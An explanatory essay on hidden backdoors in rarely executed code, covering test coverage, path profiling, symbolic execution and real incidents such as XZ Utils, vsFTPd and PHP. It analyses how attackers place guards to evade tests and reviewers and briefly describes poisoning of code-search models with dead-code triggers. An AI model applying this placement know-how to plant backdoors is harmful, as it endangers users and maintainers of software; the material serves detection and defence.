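# Backdoors in Rarely Executed Code: What Testing Misses and What Static Analysis Can Find

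## Programs, tests and hidden conditions

A backdoor in a program is a concealed way to gain access or privileges that the program would otherwise refuse. In a typical one, a programmer has written a password into the login code, and anyone who types it gets in, even without a real account. Such code can have no effect for years because it runs only when somebody supplies the right input. Ordinary users never do, and testers who don't know about it probably won't either.

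People learn most of what they know about a program's behaviour by running it. Developers test it before release, and operators monitor it afterwards. A backdoor behind a rare condition can go unnoticed because the runs they observe are only some of the possible ones. Reading the code can in principle reveal the backdoor, since the hidden branch is in the text whether or not it ever runs. A small example introduces most of the terms needed to discuss how far reading makes up for what testing misses in practice.

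### A ten-line example

The function below, in the programming language Python, works out the price of posting a parcel.

```
 1  def postage(grams):
 2      if grams > 1000:
 3          price = 9
 4          label = "heavy"
 5      else:
 6          price = 4
 7          label = "light"
 8      if grams == 48611:
 9          print("You found the hidden branch.")
10      return price, label
```

Line 2 is an ordinary branch that separates heavy parcels from light ones. Lines 8 and 9 have nothing to do with postage and print a harmless message only if a parcel weighs exactly 48,611 grams.

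A control-flow graph shows the routes through such a function. Each box is a stretch of code without branches, and each arrow is a possible step from one box to the next. The top box holds the comparison on line 2. One arrow leads from it to the "heavy" box (lines 3 and 4) and another to the "light" box (lines 6 and 7), and both boxes lead to the comparison on line 8. From there, one arrow goes to the message on line 9 and then to the return on line 10, while another goes straight to line 10. The graph has four routes from top to bottom, but only three can happen. A parcel of 48,611 grams is always heavy, so no input leads through the "light" box to the message.

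An *execution path* is the sequence of instructions and branch decisions that a program follows on one run. The comparison on line 8 is a *guard*, the condition in the code that decides whether the hidden functionality runs. The *trigger* is the input or circumstance that satisfies the guard (here the number 48611), and the *payload* is the hidden functionality itself (here the message). Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, instead uses "trigger" for the condition itself. Distinguishing the guard from the trigger is useful because someone reading the code can look for guards, whereas a tester has to find the trigger.

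Suppose a tester runs the function twice, with 500 grams and with 2,000 grams, and gets the right price both times. *Coverage* is the share of a program's lines, branches or paths that a set of runs has exercised. These two runs execute seven of the eight statements in the function's body, or 87.5% statement coverage. Each of the two comparisons can be true or false, and the runs produce three of those four outcomes, or 75%. They follow two of the three possible paths.

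Two tests are enough to meet a common coverage standard here, yet neither runs the payload. *Guidelines on Minimum Standards for Developer Verification of Software* (Black, Guttman and Okun, 2021), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends that a test suite reach at least 80% statement coverage. The guidelines also call statement coverage the weakest criterion in wide use and warn that even very high coverage "guarantees little". To cover every branch, a tester would have to find an input that reaches line 9, which is easy in this case because the number appears in the source.

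Testing is a form of *dynamic analysis*, which means judging a program by running it and observing what it does. *Static analysis* means judging a program from its source or machine code without running it. Ernst's *Static and dynamic analysis* describes the characteristic weakness of each. A dynamic analysis is precise about the runs it covers, since it records actual behaviour, but its results may not generalise to other runs. A static analysis can cover all possible runs, but there are far too many to follow one by one, so it usually works on a simplified model of the program and loses detail. In the postage function, a static analysis that followed the graph's arrows and ignored the numbers would report the impossible route along with the three real ones.

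### What counts as a backdoor

The message on line 9 gives nobody any power, so the postage function has a hidden branch but no backdoor. *Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) defines a *code-level backdoor* as hidden functionality in a program's source code that lets people who know about it gain elevated privileges or unauthorised access by using a secret trigger. Thomas and Francillon, in *Backdoors*, divide a backdoor into an input source, a trigger, a payload and a privileged state. The input source is where the deciding value comes from, such as a network connection or the system clock. The privileged state is the program's resulting condition, in which the intruder has access that the program should have refused. They argue that a backdoor needs all four parts to work, and the postage function lacks the privileged state.

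Four other things resemble a code-level backdoor closely enough to cause confusion.

| | Intent | Who can activate it | Where it lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code-level backdoor | Deliberate, to give hidden access | Someone who knows the trigger | Program code |
| Accidental vulnerability | None | Anyone who finds the flaw and can exploit it | Program code |
| Forgotten debugging feature | Deliberate, but as a tool for developers | Anyone who knows or discovers it | Program code |
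| Logic bomb | Deliberate, to do harm | Often nobody: a date or an event sets it off | Program code |
| Neural-network backdoor | Deliberate | Someone who can put the trigger into the model's input | The model's learned parameters |

Intent is the hardest of these to establish from code. Thomas and Francillon compare the system as its developer understands it, the system as it really is, and the system as its user expects it to be. A backdoor is present in the first two but not the third, while an accidental vulnerability is present only in the real system. Since nobody can inspect what a developer had in mind, they look at how control passes from trigger to payload. They treat an explicit branch, like line 8, as intentional. If the payload can be reached only through a bug, such as a buffer overflow, a planted flaw is technically indistinguishable from an honest mistake, and an investigator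 can only check the history of changes or ask what legitimate purpose the code could have. They call the suspicious cases *deniable* backdoors. All eleven real-world backdoors they tabulated used explicit branches, so none was deniable, but the sample is small and includes only backdoors that somebody found.

Definitions of a backdoor differ on whether forgotten debugging features count. NIST's glossary defines a *backdoor* as "An undocumented way of gaining access to computer system", which includes a maintenance login that a developer forgot to remove. In *ROSA*, Kokkonis, Marcozzi and colleagues (2025) also speak of unintentional backdoors and give forgotten debug access as their example. Zdziarski (2016), in *Backdoor*, is stricter and proposes that a mechanism must meet three criteria: intent, consent and access. Thomas and Francillon require intention too, though they observe that manufacturers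 often explain a discovered backdoor as left-over debug functionality. The dispute hardly matters to someone who wants dangerous code out of a product, because an intruder can use the login whatever the developer intended. It does matter to claims about where backdoors are located, because only someone who plants one deliberately can choose its location with software testing in mind.

A logic bomb has the same two parts, a guard and a payload. NIST's *logic bomb* entry describes code that somebody inserts on purpose and that triggers a malicious function when specified conditions are met. The payload typically destroys something and need not let anyone in, and the person who planted it may be far away when it runs. Logic bombs and backdoors overlap, since a backdoor can also use the clock as its input and open only during certain hours. Getting tests to reach the hidden code is difficult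 in much the same way for both.

If a backdoor's password is written in the code, anyone who reads the code can use the backdoor. However, according to *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024), the backdoor in the compression library XZ Utils could be activated only by someone who held a particular private cryptographic key. An analyst could understand this condition completely and still be unable to produce an input that satisfied it.

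Backdoors in neural networks need a separate definition because, as *DeepPayload* (2021) points out, a network consists of neurons and synapses rather than instructions and variables. The backdoor is a hidden pattern in the model that produces an output of the attacker's choosing if and only if a trigger, such as a certain object in a photograph, appears in the input. A reviewer has no equivalent of line 8 to find. Machine-learning researchers also use the phrase "code backdoor" in a different sense. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), it means a poisoned model that searches, completes or summarises code. Attackers poison such a model by making small changes to code samples, for example renaming a variable or adding a line of *dead code*, which is code that no input can cause to run or whose result the program never uses. This dead code marks the sample and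 hides no payload. An attacker could not hide the payload of a code-level backdoor in truly unreachable code, because the payload has to run.

### Who can plant one, and who looks for it

Kokkonis and colleagues distinguish attacks on open-source projects by how the backdoor gets into the program. A contributor can submit a malicious change (a *commit*) that the maintainers accept, or an intruder can take over a maintainer's account and submit it from there. Either way, the change leaves a trace in the project's history. An intruder can instead tamper with the finished release package on a distribution server, in which case a reviewer who studies the project's repository may find nothing wrong. The third route is through a dependency, a library from elsewhere that the program includes, so that the backdoor arrives with an update to that library.

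Suppliers of closed products have the same opportunity, with far less scrutiny. Kokkonis and colleagues, in *ROSA*, mention vendors of proprietary components and makers of network devices. The built-in software (*firmware*) of these devices often reaches the customer as machine code, without the source or the development history. Thomas and Francillon note that some manufacturers unknowingly ship third-party software that contains a backdoor.

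Wheeler considers a more unusual case, in which someone controls the compiler, the program that translates source code into machine code. A corrupted compiler can insert a payload that appears nowhere in the source, so even a perfect reading of the source misses it. Wheeler lists bribery and social engineering among the ways to get the necessary access, and notes that some people already have it through their jobs.

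On the defending side, the first check is usually automated. Many projects run a *continuous integration* pipeline, which compiles the program and runs its tests, typically on every commit. Some add a short session of *fuzzing*, automated testing with very many generated inputs, often limited to about ten minutes. These pipelines are meant to catch defects, and Kokkonis and colleagues state that existing pipelines cannot detect a commit that adds a hard-coded credential. The maintainers of Linux distributions, who collect software from many outside projects, can check each new release, but a release bundles many changes and can differ from the previous one by thousands or even millions of lines. Security auditors examine firmware and important libraries by hand, but this is so slow that, according to *ROSA*, it often isn't done at all.

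Kokkonis and colleagues judge that the known attacks on open-source projects were found through manual inspection and a good deal of luck. Nobody knows how many others remain undiscovered.

### The argument in four premises

The case for thinking that a rarely used branch is a good hiding place rests on four premises.

1. Dynamic analysis gives information only about code that runs.
2. Someone who knows the program can predict which code will not run in its tests.
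3. That person can still make the code run when they want to.
4. To someone who reads the program without running it, the hidden branch looks like legitimate code for a rare case.

If these premises all hold, a well-informed attacker can put a backdoor where tests will not execute it and reviewers will not notice it, but some are better supported than others.

The claim about dynamic analysis is close to true by definition, because in Ernst's account the executions that such an analysis considers are exactly those in the test suite or those observed in operation. This does not limit the number of executions, and a tool that generates millions of inputs covers far more than a few handwritten tests. But a test can run the backdoor without detecting it. A test that happened to use 48,611 grams and checked only the price would pass, because the function would still return the correct price.

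Predicting what tests will miss looks easy in the simplest cases. Black and colleagues say that dynamic testing is unlikely to uncover hard-coded passwords and encryption keys. Wheeler considers it extremely unlikely that traditional execution testing would expose a corrupted compiler, because the malicious code responds only to very specific inputs. Both are expert judgements, not measurements, and both concern narrow guards, which an attacker can write with little knowledge of the program because almost any long, arbitrary value will do. A guard built on an unusual but natural state of the program would require the attacker to know much more about it.

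The attacker must be able to reach the path, which limits how rare the condition can be. Wheeler uses "fragility" to mean the risk that a trigger fires when the attacker does not want it to, which may expose the attack, or fails to fire when the attacker does. A condition that needs a full disk and a leap day would escape most tests, but an outsider would struggle to bring it about. So the attacker wants a condition that is rare for everyone else but easy to produce on demand, which makes secret input values an obvious choice.

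Most of the disagreement is about how the branch looks to a reader. Thomas and Francillon support the premise when they describe backdoors as "essentially normal program functionality", whereas exploiting an ordinary vulnerability puts a program into a state that nobody designed. Legitimate programs also contain plenty of code that hardly ever runs, such as the handling of a failed disk. Yet Thomas and Francillon also hold that an explicit branch from trigger to payload is unambiguous evidence of intent once an analyst has found it. The premise is therefore more about noticing the branch among many others than about judging it afterwards. Anyone who reads line 8 of the postage function carefully will wonder why 48611 is there. Black and colleagues advise developers to run heuristic tools that pick out small suspicious sections of code for a person to review, which makes sense only if some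 hidden branches look different from legitimate ones.

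## What makes an execution path rare

The hidden message in the postage function appears only for a parcel of exactly 48,611 grams. If every whole number of grams from 1 to 50,000 is equally likely, that happens about once in 50,000 runs. At a factory that posts the same 48,611-gram crate every morning, it happens daily. The code is the same in both cases, so a path's rarity has to be measured as its probability under a stated *distribution*, which is a list of the circumstances in which the program might run, with a probability for each.

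A circumstance here is a pair: an input *i* and an environment *e*. The environment covers everything else that can affect the run, such as the clock, the settings and the free disk space. If D(*i*, *e*) is the probability of a pair, then

P(path) = the sum of D(*i*, *e*) over all pairs that make the program follow the path.

A *rarely executed path* is one that at least one pair produces but whose probability under D is very low. The probability can be zero, because a distribution may leave out some pairs. For example, a fixed test suite gives probability zero to every path its tests don't follow. Dead code, which no pair reaches, has probability zero under every distribution.

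There is no natural cut-off for "very low". A path with a probability of one in a million may never run in a desktop program that someone opens twice a day, but a server handling 10,000 requests a second will follow it about every 100 seconds.

A complete path can also be rare simply because the program has many branches. A program with 100 independent yes-or-no branches, each equally likely to go either way, has 2^100 paths, each with a probability of 1 in 2^100, so every run follows an extremely rare path. The combined probability of all the paths through a hidden branch is therefore a more useful measure of how rare that branch is.

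Tests and users usually give a program different distributions of inputs. A test suite may feed it a corrupted file on every build, although most customers never open one. It is more worrying when users often take a path that the tests miss. In *Efficient Path Profiling*, Ball and Larus (1996) ran standard benchmark programs on two official sets of inputs, "train" and "ref". For the Perl interpreter, the train inputs exercised only 41.8% of the paths that the ref inputs exercised, and the missing paths made up 28.1% of all path executions in the ref runs. For a database program in the same collection, the paths differed little between the two sets, with 96% in common.

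### Five kinds of branch

The fragment below could come from the software at a post office counter. Each of its five messages appears on very few days of the year, and each is rare for a different reason.

```
 1  if grams < 100 and grams > 1000:
 2      print("no number is both")
 3  if not printer_ready():
 4      print("label not printed")
 5  if form_version == 1:
 6      print("old address form")
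 7  if (month, day) == (2, 29):
 8      print("leap day")
 9  if grams == 48611:
10      print("one exact weight")
```

**Code that cannot run.** Line 2 is dead code, since no number is below 100 and above 1,000. A path can also be impossible even though every line on it can run. *Programs Follow Paths* (Ball and Larus, 1999) gives the example of one block that runs if *x* is below 10 and a later block that runs if *x* is above 100. No single run includes both unless *x* changes in between. In another of the paper's examples, a three-line fragment that handles a tree of data has twelve paths, of which only four are possible. These cases are small enough to settle by hand, but no procedure can decide for every program whether a path is possible, because the question is equivalent to the halting problem (whether an arbitrary program ever stops).

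**Code for errors.** Line 4 runs when the printer fails. The programmer had to handle that case but did not make the branch rare on purpose. How often it runs depends on the quality of the printer.

**Code for old or optional features.** Line 6 probably ran daily when the first address form was new. The code stayed the same while the forms in circulation changed, so its rarity is also accidental. An optional function that one customer in a thousand has switched on may be rare across all customers but still run every hour for that one.

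**Code for a date or a machine state.** Line 8 can run on about one day in 1,461. Running the tests 10,000 times on 1 March is no more likely to reach this leap-day branch than running them once. The same is true of any condition that stays fixed on the tester's machine. *Multi-path exploration guided by taint and probability against evasive malware* (Xu, Zhang, Qiang and colleagues, 2023) sorts the conditions of logic bombs in malicious software into time, location and language (of the system or the keyboard), all of which are facts about the environment. This kind of rarity can be accidental, as with a leap-day rule that follows the calendar or a new tax rate that follows the law, or deliberate, as when someone writing a logic bomb chooses its date.

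**Code for one particular input.** Line 10 is the clearest case of code made rare on purpose, because somebody chose 48611 out of all possible weights. Even so, a narrow condition doesn't prove a bad motive. Files in many formats begin with a fixed series of bytes, and programs that open them check for it. Random bytes would almost never pass this check, but nearly every file a real user opens does.

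### Counting what runs

The direct way to measure how often code runs is to have a tool add a counter to each arrow of the control-flow graph, which goes up each time the program follows that arrow. This adds little overhead, but the counts don't show which steps belonged to the same run. Ball and Larus's 1996 paper includes a small graph with six paths and two sets of runs that give identical counts on every arrow, even though one path runs 20 times in the first set and never in the second.

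Their solution, *path profiling*, gives each path its own counter. The tool works backwards from the end of a function, counting the routes from each box to the end. It uses these counts to assign a number to each arrow so that every route adds up to a different total. In the postage function, the arrow to the "heavy" box can get 0 and the arrow to the "light" box 2. At line 8, the arrow to the message gets 0 and the arrow past it gets 1. During a run, the program adds up the numbers on the arrows it follows, and when the function returns, it adds one to the counter for that total. After the two tests with 500 and 2,000 grams, the counters are as follows.

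| Total | Route | Count |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | heavy, message | 0 |
| 1 | heavy, no message | 1 |
| 2 | light, message | 0 |
| 3 | light, no message | 1 |

An execution count of zero doesn't show whether code can ever run. Two branches may both have a count of zero even though a parcel of 48,611 grams would trigger the first and no input could trigger the second. Anyone who wants to delete unused code can't tell the two apart from these counts either.

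Loops would make the number of paths unlimited, so the method ends a path wherever a loop starts over. It also treats each function separately. The profile therefore doesn't connect one pass through a loop with the next, or one function with another. A branch that needs the same key three times in a row can depend on that connection between passes. Melski and Reps extended the method across function boundaries in *Interprocedural Path Profiling*, and Larus recorded the whole flow of a run, including loop repetitions, in *Whole Program Paths*.

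Path profiling slowed the benchmark programs by 31% on average and 97% at worst, compared with an average of 16% for counting arrows. Joshi, Bond and Zilles reduced this slowdown with Targeted Path Profiling, which first counts arrows and then leaves out paths that contain rarely used ones. That makes sense for a compiler speeding up busy code, but it leaves out the paths that someone looking for a hidden branch needs to see.

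A bigger difficulty is that nearly all paths have a count of zero. In the 1996 measurements, a program followed 2,696 different paths on average, out of hundreds of millions to tens of billions of potential paths. Three years later, Ball and Larus put the number for Microsoft Word at more than 2^64. The numbers get this large because *N* two-way branches in sequence make 2^*N* paths, although the same branches nested inside one another make only *N* + 1. Many potential paths can never run, and there is no general way to tell which ones. Because nearly all paths have never run, a path's absence from a profile is hardly a reason for suspicion.

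### Predicting from the text

Ball and Larus (1993), in *Branch Prediction For Free*, looked for simple rules that compilers could use to predict which way a branch usually goes without first running the program. Many programs use negative numbers to report errors, so one rule predicts that a test for a number below zero will be false. Another predicts that a program will not take a branch that leads straight to the end of a function, partly because such early exits often handle errors and boundary cases.

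The researchers found that programs tended not to take branches that contain a function call. They had expected the opposite, since calls do useful work. But many conditional calls handled exceptional situations, and in many programs even printing a message was exceptional.

Across 23 programs, the combined rules predicted the wrong direction for about 20% of executed branches. Even the best possible fixed prediction for each branch would have missed about 10%, so the rules did well given that they don't require running the program. The results support the common-sense view that error handling rarely runs, and they show that this can often be predicted from the structure of the code.

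Wu and Larus (1994), in *Static Branch Frequency and Program Profile Analysis*, turned the rules into probabilities by using each rule's success rate. A comparison with a constant, for instance, fails with a probability of 84%, and a program avoids a branch containing a call with a probability of 78%. If two rules give probabilities *p* and *q* for the same outcome, the combined estimate is

*pq* / (*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)).

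Line 8 of the postage function compares the weight with a constant, and the branch it controls calls a function to print. The two rules put the chance of taking the branch at 0.16 and 0.22, which combine to about 0.05. If weights are spread evenly from 1 to 50,000 grams, the true probability is 0.00002, so the estimate is about 2,500 times too high. The rules correctly predict that the branch is unlikely, but their estimate of how unlikely is useless, because a success rate averaged over many ordinary comparisons can't reflect how unusual one number is.

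Wu and Larus did not need accurate estimates for rarely executed code. They judged their estimates by the busiest fifth of the code, where the blocks they picked out accounted for 82% of the executions within functions. A compiler writer may simply choose a probability for very rare events. Fursov set the probability for exceptions at 0.0000001 in a compiler component that implements Wu and Larus's method.

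The rules also depend on the assumption that programmers aren't trying to defeat them. In the newsgroup message *Re: static estimation of conditional branches?*, Ball (1992) conceded that a heuristic can always be defeated, but pointed out that people usually write programs to solve problems. That is a fair assumption about people who write benchmark programs, but not about someone who plants a backdoor.

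### Counting the inputs that fit

A more exact method starts from the *path condition*, the logical formula an input must satisfy to follow a given path. *Symbolic execution* finds these formulas by working through a program with unknowns in place of actual values and recording what each branch requires. For the path to the postage message, the weight must be above 1,000 and equal to 48,611. For the route through the "light" box, it must be at most 1,000 and equal to 48,611. No number satisfies both conditions, so that path is impossible, which a count of zero in a profile can't establish.

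Geldenhuys, Dwyer and Visser (2012), in *Probabilistic Symbolic Execution*, added a count. Their tool works out how many inputs satisfy the path condition and divides by the number of all possible inputs. Suppose a program reads two bytes, *x* and *y*, each of which can be any number from 0 to 255, and a path needs *x* = 200 and *y* below 16. One value of *x* and 16 values of *y* will do, so 16 of the 65,536 pairs fit:

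1/256 × 16/256 = 1/4096.

This is correct only if all pairs are equally likely. If *x* is 200 in half of all real runs and *y* is still evenly distributed and independent of *x*, the probability becomes 1/2 × 1/16 = 1/32. If *y* in real runs is always the code of a printable character, and so at least 32, the probability is zero, but an outsider could still send a smaller value on purpose.

The two bytes may also depend on each other. Suppose each byte on its own takes every value equally often. The path has a probability of 1/256 if *y* is always below 16 when *x* is 200, and zero if it never is. Separate statistics on *x* and *y* would be the same in both cases. Calculating the path's probability correctly therefore requires knowing the actual probabilities of the 16 pairs that lead to it and adding them up.

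Geldenhuys and colleagues use as their main example a function that classifies triangles by the lengths of their sides. With sides from −1,000 to 1,000, they calculate a probability of 1.25 × 10^-7 for an equilateral triangle, or about one in eight million. But seven-eighths of those inputs include a side of zero or less, and people who draw triangles for work will enter three equal sides far more often. The rarity of this condition therefore depends on the distribution of inputs, and the condition is legitimate even where it is rare.

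Their second example shows how much the assumed range of values matters. They studied short random sequences of four operations that add numbers to a data structure or delete them. The least likely branch had a probability of 0.0046 when the numbers ranged from 0 to 9, but only 0.00012 when they ranged from 0 to 499. A deletion changes the structure only if the number is already in it, which is less likely when numbers are drawn at random from a wider range.

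In the random tests meant to confirm these results, none of the million sequences reached the branch, although a probability of 0.00012 implies that about 120 should have. The tests may have drawn their numbers differently from what the calculation assumed. If so, the discrepancy illustrates how sensitive these figures are to the way inputs are chosen.

The other weakness is the amount of computation required. The 2012 tool handled only simple arithmetic on whole numbers and could not cope with sequences of 14 free operations, the length needed to expose a known bug. Other methods give up some precision for speed. In *Statistical Symbolic Execution with Informed Sampling*, Filieri, Păsăreanu and colleagues examine a random sample of the symbolic paths. *PReach* (2022) estimates the share of values that satisfies each branch condition and combines these shares in a model of the program's control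 flow. In *On the Probabilistic Symbolic Analysis of Programs*, Filieri, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2014) replace the uniform inputs with a usage profile, which describes how likely different inputs are in practice. The result is then only as good as the profile, and a profile of normal use does not include an attacker who knows the trigger.

### Using the estimates to decide where to look

Testers can use this knowledge to focus on paths that programs rarely take. Once Geldenhuys and colleagues knew that the unreached branches belonged to deletions, they made the last operation a deletion more than 90% of the time, and the tests then reached every branch under study. They also suggest steering automatic test generation towards unlikely paths. Xu and colleagues also target unlikely branches, in malware. Their system estimates how likely each branch is from earlier runs, then forces the program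 to take branches, starting with the least likely.

To check conditions that depend on a date, a tester can run a program twice, changing only the date, and compare the paths. Ball and Larus illustrate this with a program that stores years as two digits and calculates people's ages. Before 2000, no run follows the path for college graduates under 15, because the data contain no such people. In 2001 the subtraction gives negative ages, so the program counts everyone as under 15 and the path appears. For years after 2015, every line can run again, so a record of single lines could miss the fault, but a record of paths would still show the unusual combination of "under 15" and "graduate".

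An unexpected probability can also point to a bug. Geldenhuys and colleagues listed the least likely paths through a program that stores numbers in a tree, and some of those paths involved deleting a number that an earlier step had already deleted. Such paths should have been common, because a deletion from an empty tree has nothing to remove. The researchers read the code to find out why they were rare and discovered that the program never removed the tree's first element. The bug was already there in 2006, when Visser and two other colleagues used the same program in a testing study and did not notice it.

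## Why placement depends on knowing how the program runs

To hide a backdoor from tests and still activate it at will, an attacker needs a path that almost never runs on inputs from testers and ordinary users but almost always runs on inputs the attacker chooses. Meeting both requirements without disrupting the program or puzzling a reviewer is harder than meeting either alone.

### Four requirements in conflict

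The attacker needs to hide the backdoor in code that the tests don't run, so they have to know what the tests do. This is easy in an open-source project, because anyone can read the tests, and automated pipelines routinely produce coverage reports. Kokkonis and colleagues fuzzed 337 code changes from 12 open-source projects and reached only about 32% of the changed lines on average, mainly because the *harnesses*, the small programs that pass generated inputs to the project's code, often didn't call the part that had changed. An insider can find such gaps as easily as a developer can. But the gaps tend to close, and fuzzing with modern harnesses reached nearly all of the changed code. An attacker who uses a gap therefore depends on nobody improving the tests.

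The attacker must also be able to reach the path on demand. This takes knowledge of the program's *data flow*, the route a value follows from where it enters the program to where the program uses it. Suppose the software at the post office counter calls the postage function like this:

```
def charge(scale_reading):
    grams = round(scale_reading, -1)
    return postage(grams)
```

The second line rounds the weight to the nearest 10 grams. The postage function therefore receives 48,610 for a parcel of 48,611 grams, and the hidden message never appears. A tester who calls the function directly with 48611 still sees it. Tests can reach the hidden code but customers can't, which is the opposite of what whoever planted it wanted. The same thing happens if the scales at the counter only go up to 30 kilograms, a limit that reading the code would not reveal.

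A backdoor has to leave the program's normal results, speed and stability unchanged. The guard runs every time the program reaches it, even though the payload may run only once a year. Comparing a weight with 48611 takes no noticeable time, but a guard that searches memory or does cryptographic calculations slows down every ordinary run. The attacker therefore needs to know how often that part of the program runs and on what kind of machine.

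Finally, the branch has to fit the code around it. A reviewer expects a postage function to compare weights with the limits in the price list, such as 1,000 grams, and 48611 isn't one of them. A branch for parcels of exactly 1,000 grams would look more natural, but testers often try values at the limit, and customers send such parcels too. So a condition that looks ordinary is also more likely to come true by accident.

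The five branches in the post office fragment show what can happen if someone picks a place for a payload at random. A payload behind the impossible weight never runs. One behind the printer failure runs when the printer breaks, which an outsider can't arrange. Anyone can reach the leap-day branch, but only on 29 February. An outsider could send in an old address form, but so could any customer who still has one, and the developers may have kept a test for it. Only the branch for one exact weight works on demand, provided the number reaches the guard unchanged, and a reviewer would find that branch the hardest to explain.

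The first requirement is the one an attacker is most likely to meet by luck, because fuzzing leaves so much code untouched. Meeting the first two together by luck is less likely, because developers have the most reason to test the code that outsiders can reach most easily.

An attacker can avoid much of this work by putting the guard where outside data enters the program and having it check for a secret value. Most of the backdoors in Kokkonis and colleagues' experiments, some real and some made for research, work this way. The guards check for a particular value in an image's metadata, a character in a PDF comment or a keyword in a database query.

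### Three backdoors with simple triggers

Three attacks on open-source projects followed this simple pattern. The earliest was on ProFTPD, a file server that uses FTP, an old file-transfer protocol. CERT-Renater's *ProFTPD Compromise Report* (2010) relays the project's account that attackers broke into its main distribution server at about 20:00 UTC on 28 November 2010 and replaced the source code of version 1.3.3c with a copy containing a backdoor. According to Debian's *CVE-2010-20103*, the trigger was a hidden FTP command that let the sender run any instruction on a server running the altered version, with *root* privileges, which give full control of the machine. Daniel Austin noticed the altered source code, and the project heard about it on 1 December and soon replaced the files. Because the same distribution server supplied the official mirrors, the project warned everyone who had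 downloaded version 1.3.3c up to 2 December.

A checksum is a short value calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. The operating system FreeBSD keeps a list of the checksums it expects for the programs its users download and build, which should have limited the damage. But Farmer (2010), in *ftp/proftpd 1.3.3c with a version which contained a backdoor*, reported that for several hours that Wednesday the list contained the checksum of the compromised file. Somebody had apparently updated the list to match the download, so the check would have passed the compromised file during those hours.

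Seven months later, an attacker replaced the release of another FTP server program, vsFTPd. A username containing ":)" opened a command line with root privileges. Shnurapet's *vsftpd in the news* quotes the alert from the program's author, Chris Evans, who observed that the attacker had not disguised the code. The file also failed its signature check, a cryptographic test that a file comes from its author. Secunia reports that Evans credited Mathias Kresin with the discovery.

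The backdoor was available for a few days at most. Solar Designer and HD Moore (2011), on the oss-security mailing list, used file dates on a mirror in Namibia to place the swap between 14:15 UTC on 30 June and 23:35 UTC on 1 July 2011. Evans announced the backdoor on 3 July. The attacker had set the file's date back to February to match the original. Evans (2011), in *Re: vsftpd download backdoored*, found it strange that someone so careful about the date had left compiled files in the package, which changed its size drastically.

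Evans also pointed out that the backdoor didn't report new installations to anyone, so it was unclear how the attacker would have identified victims (Help Net Security, *Backdoor in the latest version of vsftpd*). To activate a backdoor on demand, an attacker must know both its trigger and where it is installed.

The attack on PHP, a programming language used by many websites, went through the project's repository. The Record (2021) describes the trigger as a web request with a header beginning with "zerodium", the name of a company that trades in ways to break into software. The server would then run code included in the request. The attacker submitted the change under the name of PHP's founder, Rasmus Lerdorf. According to WeLiveSecurity (2021), the attacker described it as a minor typo fix. Developers noticed it in a routine review of recent changes and reverted it at once.

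Nikita Popov, one of the main PHP developers, sent the access logs to the PHP developers' mailing list. The first malicious change arrived at 20:58 Pacific time on 27 March 2021. Popov removed the backdoor, but a second change, made under his name, restored it at 09:13 the next morning. Kokkonis and colleagues interpret this sequence as an attempt to hide the backdoor by spreading it over several changes, but by Popov's account the defenders made the removal. The attacker had used passwords, possibly from a leaked user database. The changes were in a version that the project did not plan to release until the end of the year, as PHP.Watch's *Update to recent git.php.net incident* (2021) explains, so they never got into an official release.

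In all three cases, the attackers' code compared incoming text with a secret at a point where the program already handled text from strangers. The attackers had to know where that point was, but little else about how the program ran.

### XZ Utils

The attackers who put a backdoor into XZ Utils had to know far more. Many Linux systems include the project's compression library, liblzma, but the attackers' target was *sshd*, the OpenSSH server program that lets people log in to a machine over a network.

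When Freund (2024) disclosed the attack in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, he noted that OpenSSH doesn't use liblzma. But Debian and several other Linux distributions modify sshd to send status messages to systemd, the program that starts services on those machines, and systemd's library depends on liblzma. Someone who had read all the source code of OpenSSH and XZ Utils would not have found this connection, because it existed only on machines where a distribution had added it.

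Most of the malicious code was in the project's repository, inside two compressed files that looked like test data. Freund observed that no test in version 5.6.0 used them. The instruction to unpack them was only in the release package, so a library built from the repository was clean, and any test of that build ran without the backdoor. Even the release package produced the backdoor only when the machine was building a Debian or RPM package (the formats that most major distributions use) for Linux on x86-64 processors, with a particular set of standard tools. Freund thought the packaging condition was probably meant to make the problem harder for investigators to reproduce.

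On an installed system, the code made more checks before it did anything substantial. The program had to be sshd in its usual location. Its environment had to specify a language but no terminal type, and certain debugging settings had to be absent. These conditions hold when the machine starts the server automatically, but not when a developer starts it by hand in a terminal. This is why Freund could not at first reproduce the slowdown when he started sshd outside systemd.

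If the checks passed, the code searched the program's memory for the place where sshd calls a function that checks cryptographic keys during a login. It redirected that call to itself and apparently still ran the normal check, so ordinary users could log in. Only the holder of a particular private key could trigger the payload, so it would almost never run.

The preparation ran often, because it happened whenever sshd started under the right conditions, and sshd normally starts a fresh copy of itself for each connection. Freund timed a failed login at 0.299 seconds with the clean library and 0.807 seconds with the compromised one. On an older machine, displaying sshd's help text took about half a second when the backdoor was active and about a hundredth of a second when it wasn't. The backdoor spent most of the extra time searching the tables that list the names and locations of functions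 in memory. The attackers had carefully met the first two requirements but failed the third, because such a strict guard needed a lot of set-up on every ordinary run.

Version 5.6.0 also caused crashes in some configurations, and errors in Valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory. Freund traced these to a memory layout that differed from the one the backdoor was written for. The attackers had planned for the distributions' modified sshd and for the habits of people who debug it, but they had guessed wrong about the layout on some machines. They tried to work around the errors and adjusted the code in version 5.6.1.

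They also switched off the fuzzing in the project's automated pipeline. Kokkonis and colleagues suggest they did this because code that fuzzing can't reach appears as a gap in the coverage reports, which developers read to close such gaps. A guard strict enough to keep the tests out may therefore draw attention to the code behind it.

According to Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024), the project released version 5.6.0 in late February 2024 and version 5.6.1 on 9 March. The backdoor had been public for about a month when Freund reported it on 29 March, and the distributions that had adopted it had mostly done so in pre-release versions. Freund had noticed the slow logins and Valgrind errors on a Debian system over several weeks and at first suspected only Debian's own package. To find the cause, he recorded the branches that sshd took with the backdoor active and inactive, and looked for where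 the two runs diverged. Running the program exposed the backdoor even though nobody had triggered the payload.

### A common path that installation never runs

The npm package *indexed-btree* (2026) put malicious code where programs would run it often. npm is the public registry from which JavaScript programmers download libraries, and the package imitated *sorted-btree*, a legitimate library for keeping data in order. Malicious npm packages have often used install scripts, which run automatically when someone installs the package. The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Package indexed-btree Hid Its Loader in Runtime Code Before Removal* (2026) reports that *indexed-btree* had none. Its loader, the code that starts the malware, was in `set()`, the method that programs call to store an item.

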